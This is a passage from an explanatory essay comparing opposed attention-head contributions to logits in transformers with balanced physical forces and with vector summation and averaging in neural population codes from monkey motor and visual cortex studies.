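Zeng's measure of which instruction wins has the same fault as the first calculation, because it divides one side's contribution by the total. Massin's method avoids this. In the Golden Gate example, "California" trails "Nevada" by 2, with +4 from the recalling head, −5 from the suppressing head and −1 from everything else. The +4 cancels part of the combined −6 and gets no share of the deficit. If we divide the deficit in proportion to the two negative contributions, the suppressing head is responsible for five-sixths of it.

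Shares of this kind explain why "Nevada" is more likely than "California", but they don't explain well why "California" still has a 9% chance. The recalling head gets no share of the deficit, but without it the chance of "California" would be 0.2%. Ablation measures the difference each head makes, including heads that favored the less likely token, and for most research purposes that is what people want to know.

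### What balanced pulls leave behind

The block between the two ropes stands still, like a block that nobody is pulling, but it is under tension. A spring balance tied into either rope would read 100 newtons, and sensitive instruments would show that the block is very slightly stretched.

Massin emphasizes that balanced forces stretch or squeeze a body that has some size, whereas a body in free fall under gravity alone is under no stress, and a scale that falls with it reads zero. The barge's sideways pulls cancel, yet they could split the hull, so the builder should reinforce it crosswise. Wilson thinks we can describe such differences without component forces. Someone who rejects component forces can therefore still accept that balanced pulls have a detectable effect.

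Physicists often treat a body as a point with no size, which cannot stretch. A point under two equal and opposite pulls is in the same state as a point left alone. It differs only in that it would accelerate if one pull stopped, and the evidence for that is outside the point, in whatever is pulling it.

If two heads in one layer write exactly opposite vectors, the vectors cancel like equal and opposite pulls on a point. If one head writes +5 for "California" and the other writes −5, the stream leaving the layer contains no trace of either. The evidence remains only in the heads' own attention weights and lists of 128 numbers, which no later component reads.

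Unlike two pulls that act at the same time, opposed contributions from different layers can have effects before they cancel. Suppose a component in layer 10 writes the +5 and a component in layer 20 writes the opposite vector. An MLP layer between them, say in layer 15, reads the stream while the +5 is still there, and it might respond by raising "San Francisco" by 1. After layer 20, the vector for "California" is gone, but the +1 for "San Francisco" remains, so later components still receive an indirect effect of the +5.

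Creary noted that forces give a body the same net effect whether they act together or one after another. Similarly, the order of the terms in a transformer's final sum makes no difference to the total. But the order does affect which components read which terms, so two contributions that cancel in the total may still have affected other components along the way.

Researchers could look for this kind of trace by removing both opposed outputs at once. If the pair cancelled without any effect, every later output and every logit would stay the same. If something changed, a component between them must have read the first output. Ablating only one wouldn't distinguish these cases, since it changes the sum in both. The test would suit L0H2 and its erasing heads, because nobody has yet identified a component that uses L0H2's output before they erase it. The erasing heads also do other work, so researchers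 would have to remove only the part of their output that cancels L0H2's.

Real heads seldom write exactly opposite vectors. More often, two heads' outputs cancel on one logit difference but not in other directions. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the lead of "California" over "Nevada" is the first number after normalisation. One head writes (5, 3), another writes (−5, 2), and everything else adds up to (3, 4). The two heads' contributions to the first number cancel, while their contributions to the second add up to 5. This reverses the case of a barge towed from opposite banks, where the sideways pulls cancel and the useful forward pulls add.

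Without the two heads, normalisation (in the RMSNorm version) divides by $\sqrt{(3^2+4^2)/2}$, or about 3.5, and the lead is 0.85. With them, the stream is (3, 9), the divisor is about 6.7 and the lead is 0.45. "California" goes from 2.3 times as probable as "Nevada" to 1.6 times, although the two heads' contributions to the lead sum to zero. The drop isn't a sign of conflict, because two heads that wrote (0, 3) and (0, 2) would have caused the same drop without any opposed contributions to this pair.

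### Competition or mere opposition

Whether opposed forces compete depends on what they act on. Two balanced pulls on a point meet three of the four conditions for rival processes: they have separate sources, each would move the point by itself, and they oppose each other in a quantity that matters. They do not meet the fourth, which requires hindrance, a trace or a cost, because each pull is as strong as it would be alone. Balanced pulls on a real block do meet it, because they put the block under tension.

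Massin might object that balanced forces do hinder each other, even when they act on a point, because on his account every force has the power to prevent an opposite force from accelerating a body, and a balanced force is using that power. But a balanced force prevents the other force's effect on the body without making that force any weaker. If preventing an outcome were enough for competition, the words in the spam filter would compete too. Spurrett uses the philosopher Roy Bhaskar's distinction between exercising a tendency and fulfilling it. An aspirin may do everything aspirin does while the headache persists. Likewise, a balanced force exercises its tendency in full even though the block doesn't move.

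The recalling head in the Golden Gate example exercises its tendency without fulfilling it. It adds its full +4 to the logit for "California", but another token still ends up with a higher logit. So when a model fails to give an answer, something inside it may still have raised that answer's logit, and a large contribution to the losing answer doesn't show that anything interfered with that contribution.

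Opposed logit contributions from the same layer are like forces pulling a point in opposite directions, so they are opposed but don't compete. Opposed contributions from different layers may compete, but only if the earlier output affects something before the later one cancels it, or if the earlier component changes what the later one writes. Neither effect can be identified from the final sum alone.

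Size also matters differently in the two cases. Larger balanced forces strain a block more, but exactly opposite vectors from the same layer cancel completely in the residual stream, however large they are.

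## Vector summation in neural population codes compared with summed logits

Neuroscientists describe parts of the brain in which many neurons each favour their own direction of movement. Adding up their activity gives a single direction that perhaps none of them favours, much as two horses on opposite banks can tow a barge straight ahead although neither pulls that way.

### The population vector

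In the classic study, *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986) recorded single neurons in the motor cortex, a brain area that helps control movement. Monkeys held down a central button and then reached for whichever of eight surrounding buttons lit up.

For 224 of the 282 neurons, the firing rate (the number of electrical impulses per second) followed a simple formula:

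$$d(\mathbf{M}) = b + k\cos\theta$$

Here $d(\mathbf{M})$ is the neuron's firing rate during a movement $\mathbf{M}$, and $\theta$ is the angle between that movement and the neuron's preferred direction, in which it fires fastest. The constants $b$ and $k$ differ from neuron to neuron. For one neuron, both were about 17, so it fired about 35 times per second in its preferred direction, 17 times at right angles to it, and hardly at all in the opposite direction.

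A single neuron of this kind cannot specify a direction. This one would fire about 26 times per second for any movement 60 degrees away from its preferred direction, and in three dimensions those movements form a whole cone. Georgopoulos and colleagues therefore combined all 224 neurons. They represented each as an arrow along its preferred direction, $\mathbf{C}_i$, with a length equal to the change in its firing rate from $b$:

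$$\mathbf{P}(\mathbf{M})=\sum_{i=1}^{224}\big(d_i(\mathbf{M})-b_i\big)\,\mathbf{C}_i$$

If a neuron fires more slowly than its $b$, the length is negative and the arrow points the other way. The sum, $\mathbf{P}$, is the population vector. The actual reach direction generally fell inside a 95% confidence cone around it. *Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets in three-dimensional space* (Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz, 1988), a follow-up with 475 neurons, described each neuron's contribution as a vote.

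Two invented neurons illustrate the arithmetic for movements on a flat surface. One prefers rightward movements and the other upward movements, and both have $b = 20$ and $k = 10$.

| Movement | Right-preferring neuron fires | Up-preferring neuron fires | Arrows | Sum points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° above rightward | 28.7 | 25 | 8.7 right, 5 up | 30° above rightward |
| 45° above rightward | 27.1 | 27.1 | 7.1 right, 7.1 up | 45° above rightward |
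| Straight left | 10 | 20 | 10 left, none up or down | Straight left |

Neither neuron prefers a direction 30 degrees above rightward, but their arrows add up to it. Leaving out the second neuron's arrow would make the prediction wrong by 30 degrees, rather than resolve a competition in favour of "right".

In this code, the arrows of neurons with opposite preferences point the same way. A third neuron that prefers left would fire 11.3 times per second during the first movement in the table, which is below its $b$, so its arrow would flip and point 8.7 to the right. In general, a neuron's arrow has length $k\cos\theta$, and the part of it that lies along the movement is $k\cos^2\theta$, which is never negative. If every neuron followed the formula exactly, no arrow would point against the movement, and only the sideways parts would cancel, like the sideways pulls on the barge. Real neurons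 are noisy, so some arrows will point partly backwards on some reaches.

In the Golden Gate example, by contrast, the recalling and suppressing heads make opposing contributions of +4 and −5 to the lead of "California" over "Nevada", which decides the answer.

### Adding, averaging or choosing

Researchers use the population vector to predict a movement from neural recordings. The brain also has to turn the activity of many neurons into one movement, and it might do so by adding their signals, averaging them or acting on the strongest.

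Researchers have studied this question most closely in the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain that helps to produce saccades, the fast jumps of the eyes from one point to another. Each neuron there favours a particular jump, $\mathbf{M}_n$. *Microstimulation in a spiking neural network model of the midbrain superior colliculus* gives the two main formulas for combining them, which in simplified form are

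$$\mathbf{S}_{\text{avg}}=\frac{\sum_n F_n\mathbf{M}_n}{\sum_n F_n},\qquad \mathbf{S}_{\text{sum}}=\zeta\sum_n K_n\mathbf{M}_n$$

$F_n$ is a neuron's firing rate, $K_n$ is the number of impulses it fires, and $\zeta$ is a small constant. In the first formula, a neuron affects the jump only through its share of the total activity, whereas in the second, every impulse moves the eye a little further.

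Silencing some of the neurons can distinguish averaging from summation. Suppose three equally active groups, which favour jumps of 8, 10 and 12 degrees, together produce a jump of 10 degrees. If the middle group is silenced, averaging still gives 10 degrees, but summation gives only 6.7. For a jump of 12 degrees, the active groups might favour 10, 12 and 14 degrees. Without the 10-degree group, averaging gives 13 degrees, which is too far, and summation gives 8.7.

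In 1988, researchers used the local anaesthetic lidocaine to silence a small part of the colliculus in monkeys. Consistent with averaging, eye jumps to the place that the silenced neurons favoured stayed accurate, while jumps to places around it landed too far from it.

In *Double Stimulation in a Spiking Neural Network Model of the Midbrain Superior Colliculus*, Kasap and van Opstal (2018) describe a puzzle. When experimenters stimulate two places in the colliculus at once, the eye's jump is roughly a weighted average of the jumps that each place would produce alone, but recordings from single neurons suggest that the effects of all the impulses add up.

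Summation and apparent averaging could both occur if the two places inhibit each other. Suppose each would fire 100 impulses alone but only 50 when both are active. Adding up every impulse then gives the average of the two jumps. The eye movement would look like averaging but result from competition between the two places, followed by addition. Measuring only the final movement could not distinguish this from true averaging.

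### Two signals in visual area MT

Area MT of the visual cortex contains neurons that respond most strongly to particular directions of motion. Neighbouring neurons respond most strongly to similar directions, so a weak current through an electrode can add a signal for one direction while a monkey watches something move in another.

In 1994, Salzman and Newsome gave monkeys eight directions to choose from. The monkeys tended to choose either the direction they saw or the one the stimulated neurons preferred, and seldom chose one in between. This is a winner-take-all result, as if the brain had compared the signals and acted on the stronger.

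Groh, Born and Newsome (1997), in *How is a sensory map read Out?*, instead had monkeys follow a moving target with their eyes. They ran 122 experiments on smooth pursuit, the slow movement that keeps the eyes on a target, and another 122 on saccades to moving targets. The results were:

| Effect of stimulation | Pursuit | Saccades |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two motions | 55 | 70 |
| Sum of the two motions | 6 | 2 |
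| Apparent impairment of motion processing | 47 | 41 |
| No effect | 14 | 9 |

Averaging was far more common than summation, but it accounts for fewer than half of the pursuit experiments. In more than a third, the current seems only to have disrupted the monkey's processing of motion.

The task could explain why one experiment found a choice and the other an average. A monkey that must pick one of eight answers can ignore the weaker signal, whereas an eye that is already moving can take a speed and direction between the two signals. Nichols and Newsome (2002), in *Middle temporal visual area microstimulation influences veridical judgments of motion direction*, removed the fixed choices and let monkeys report any direction. Neurons with widely different preferred directions then shaped the report together, while neurons with nearly opposite ones competed, so the angle between the signals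 also matters.

The angle should matter for a geometric reason. The average of two arrows of length 1 has length $\cos(\varphi/2)$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between them. The average is 0.87 long at 60 degrees, 0.5 at 120 degrees, and only 0.09 at 170 degrees, where it hardly indicates a direction. Two exactly opposite signals average to zero, so an animal that needs to report a direction does better to choose one of them.

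*A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment* describes a simulated network that can average two signals or select one, without a separate part that decides which to do. Its neurons excite others with similar preferences and inhibit the network broadly. When the visual and electrical signals are close in direction, the network settles on a direction between them, and when they are far apart, it settles on one or the other. The simulation shows that this mechanism is possible, but a real brain might use a different one.

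Distance within the brain can have a similar effect. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of stimulation experiments, reports what happened when monkeys had to detect weak currents at two places in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. When the places were less than a millimetre apart, the currents added up. When they were further apart, detection was only as good as for the stronger current alone. The review warns that brain circuits may not process electrical stimulation as they do natural signals, a caution that also applies to the MT experiments.

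### One plan at a time

The dorsal premotor cortex, just in front of the motor cortex, is active while an animal prepares to reach. In 2005, Cisek and Kalaska reported that when monkeys saw two possible targets and did not yet know which was correct, neurons for both targets became active. The idea that this area plans both reaches at once was influential. In 2016, Dekleva, Ramkumar and colleagues still wrote, in the introduction to *Uncertainty leads to persistent effects on reach representations in dorsal premotor cortex*, that the area appears to represent all possible actions simultaneously.

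The early evidence came from one electrode at a time, so researchers had to average each neuron's activity over many trials. Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018) explain how this can mislead in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron fires 40 times per second when the monkey plans a reach in its preferred direction, 10 times for the opposite reach and 20 times for a reach to the side. If the monkey plans the preferred reach on half of the trials and the opposite reach on the other half, the neuron averages 25, and so do neurons that prefer the opposite reach. Both groups average more than the 20 they would fire for a reach to the side, so both seem moderately active, although the monkey never planned both reaches on the same trial.

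Cisek and Kalaska checked whether a monkey planned both reaches or picked one target at random by measuring how often a neuron's activity exceeded its usual level for sideways targets. The figure would be about half if the monkey picked at random and would move towards 100% if it planned both reaches. Dekleva and colleagues repeated the check on their own recordings, and it indicated two plans. But it also indicated two plans in simulated data from an animal that made only one plan per trial and nearly always chose the same target.

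The way the check selects neurons probably explains this false alarm. It keeps only neurons whose favourite pair of targets in the two-target trials lines up with their preferred direction. If a monkey nearly always plans to go right, the right-preferring neurons are active on most left–right trials, so the check keeps them. The left-preferring neurons appear inactive for that pair, so the check excludes them.

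Dekleva and colleagues recorded more than 100 neurons at once in each of two monkeys, so they could examine single trials. They summarised the activity at each moment as a point in a ten-dimensional space. Points from one-target trials formed a separate cluster for each direction, and they measured how close the points from two-target trials came to each of the clusters for the two target directions.

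In simulations of a brain that planned both reaches, 84% of the points for one monkey and 87% for the other passed the threshold for a double plan. In the real two-target trials, only 6% and 3% did, compared with 3% and 1% in trials with a single target. The monkeys seem to have planned one reach and switched if the cue required it.

The monkeys reached for the wrong target on 16% and 27% of trials. In over 90% of these errors, they had either kept their first plan despite the cue or returned to it at the last moment. Dekleva and colleagues suggest that another brain area might have overridden the cue, or that the premotor cortex itself might resist leaving an initial plan. In behavior, these errors resemble a model answering "EU" after an instruction to answer "USA". But the recordings support an account closer to the Stoic one, in which a single process switches between options, than to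 Plutarch's, in which there are two parties.

Monkeys might plan both reaches in other tasks. In this one, the targets were always directly opposite each other, the monkeys didn't have to memorise anything, and they had plenty of time. Dekleva and colleagues also acknowledge that long training could teach the premotor cortex to represent both reaches.

### A word between two words

When people must start reaching before they know which of two targets is correct, they often aim between them at first. Some researchers interpret this as an average of two plans, but it could also be a single plan that keeps both targets within reach. Either way, people can aim between the targets because there is always a direction between two others.

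There is usually no token between two others. Suppose only "left" and "right" are plausible next tokens, and one head adds 3 to the logit of "left" while another adds 3 to that of "right". The model then gives each a probability of 50%, and the sampler picks one. Averaging the two directions would instead give "straight ahead".

The residual stream does have intermediates, however, because it holds vectors. Take a stream with two numbers, in which the unembedding vector is (1, 0) for "black", (0, 1) for "white" and (0.8, 0.8) for "grey". One head writes (4, 0) and another writes (0, 4). With the normalising divisor set to 1, the contributions are:

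| | black | white | grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 4 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Second head | 0 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Logit | 4 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Probability | 8% | 8% | 85% |

With only the first head, "black" would get a probability of 68%. With both heads, "grey" is by far the most likely token, although it is not the token that either head favours most. The two heads push in opposite directions on "black" versus "white", but their contributions to "grey" add up, as the vectors of two neurons do.

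This works only because the vocabulary contains a token whose vector lies between the other two. Training could well produce such vectors for words like "grey", but nothing guarantees one for every pair. No word is halfway between an answer in English and an answer in French, for example. In such cases, the sum produces a split distribution, and decoding then selects a token.

A split distribution also produces behaviour like that of Salzman and Newsome's monkeys, who chose one direction on some trials and the other on the rest. We can't tell from the choices alone how the system made them. The network simulated in *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism* reaches its choice through inhibition between neurons. When a transformer gives two options logits of 3 and 3, it selects neither, and the sampling program makes the choice.

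### What plays the part of inhibition?

Neurons in MT hinder one another. Born and Bradley (2005) report in their review of MT that a neuron that responds to dots moving in its preferred direction responds less when other dots move in a different direction at the same time. The effect is roughly divisive, meaning that the second motion reduces the response by a proportion. Neurons in V1, which supply much of MT's input, show little of this effect, which suggests mutual inhibition where V1's signals reach MT. Part of the effect is probably gain normalisation, in which neurons' responses shrink as the total activity around them grows.

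The suppression weakens when the two motions appear at different depths. This makes sense if suppression serves to remove noise, because opposite motions at different depths probably come from different objects, and averaging them would be pointless.

Several operations in a transformer resemble parts of this:

| Operation | Effect on rivals | Difference from MT |
|---|---|---|
| Final softmax | A rise in one token's logit lowers the others' probabilities | Comes after every component has written |
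| Normalisation of the stream | A larger total shrinks every contribution | Shrinks all directions equally |
| Softmax in an attention head | A higher score for one position leaves less weight for the others | Ignores whether the positions agree |
| A later head such as L10H7 | Lowers the logit of a token that earlier heads raised | Acts in one direction only |

Attention is the closest match to the suppression in MT, because it can weaken one signal before the model adds it to the others. But a second copy of an instruction would take attention weight from the first just as a contradictory turn would, whereas the suppression in MT depends on the direction and depth of the competing motion.

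Inhibition between neurons also runs in both directions and continues over time, so a small early advantage can grow. In *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions*, Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) found that stimulating MT sped up monkeys' choices of the direction the stimulated neurons preferred and slowed their choices of the opposite direction. A transformer, by contrast, runs through its layers only once per token, so two components cannot keep suppressing each other until one prevails.

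### Who reads the sum?

The population vector may exist only in the experimenter's calculations. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System than Representational Tuning* describes the usual procedure, in which researchers estimate each neuron's preferred direction from recorded reaches and then add up the vectors. This procedure doesn't require the brain to compute the same sum. The alternative in the title treats neural activity as a system whose present state drives its next state, so a neuron's firing may have more to do with producing that sequence than with representing a direction.

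Simple addition can also give the wrong answer. For example, one neuron might prefer rightward movement and another might prefer movement 60 degrees above rightward. During a movement straight up, the first neuron's arrow has length zero, so the sum points along the second neuron's preferred direction, 30 degrees away from the actual movement. The method works when preferred directions are spread evenly, and those that Georgopoulos and colleagues found covered the full range.

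Population vectors have recovered direction in many tasks. In an experiment described in *Motor directional tuning across brain areas*, monkeys pushed against a fixed handle, and the vector pointed along the net force although the arm didn't move. *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* reports similar success with finger and wrist movements, for which 132 of 176 neurons had a preferred direction. These results show that researchers can recover the direction from neural activity. Like the probe results on Llama 3.1 8B, they don't show that the system uses the direction in that form.

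*A vector calculus for neural computation in the cerebellum* found weights without fitting them to behaviour. It examined eye movements and Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellar cortex and fire frequent simple spikes and rarer complex spikes. The researchers derived each cell's weight from its complex spikes and multiplied it by the rate of its simple spikes. The sum over all cells along the direction of the movement changed sign when the eye began to slow down. Because the weights were not chosen to match the movement, this agreement is better evidence that the sum matters to the brain than a match using fitted weights would be.

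For a transformer, researchers know the weights exactly, because the model applies the unembedding matrix to the total in the residual stream. The debate about the colliculus therefore has a definite answer here, which is that a plain transformer adds, and any winner-take-all step happens in the program that picks the token. Only the separate contributions to the logits resemble the population arrows, since they too exist only in researchers' calculations.

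### Averages over prompts

Researchers can also inspect a transformer without the averaging that misled neuroscientists. A neuron's activity varies from trial to trial, but a model given the same prompt computes the same contributions each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. One run is therefore enough to show whether two heads are opposed on that prompt.

The problem also arises when researchers average over many prompts, as studies of attention heads commonly do. Suppose one head adds 4 to a logit difference on half of the prompts, another subtracts 4 on the other half, and each contributes nothing otherwise. Their averages are +2 and −2, so they appear to oppose each other steadily, although they are never both active on the same prompt. Averaging can also hide a head's effect when its contributions have opposite signs on different prompts, as with the head in Pythia-6.9B that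 favours the copied word for places and the remembered fact for languages.

A simple correction is to take the smaller absolute value of the two contributions on each prompt, or zero if they have the same sign, and average the result over prompts. In this example, the value is zero on every prompt. If the two heads instead contributed +2 and −2 every time, it would be 2. The heads oppose each other only in the second case, although each head's average contribution is the same in both.
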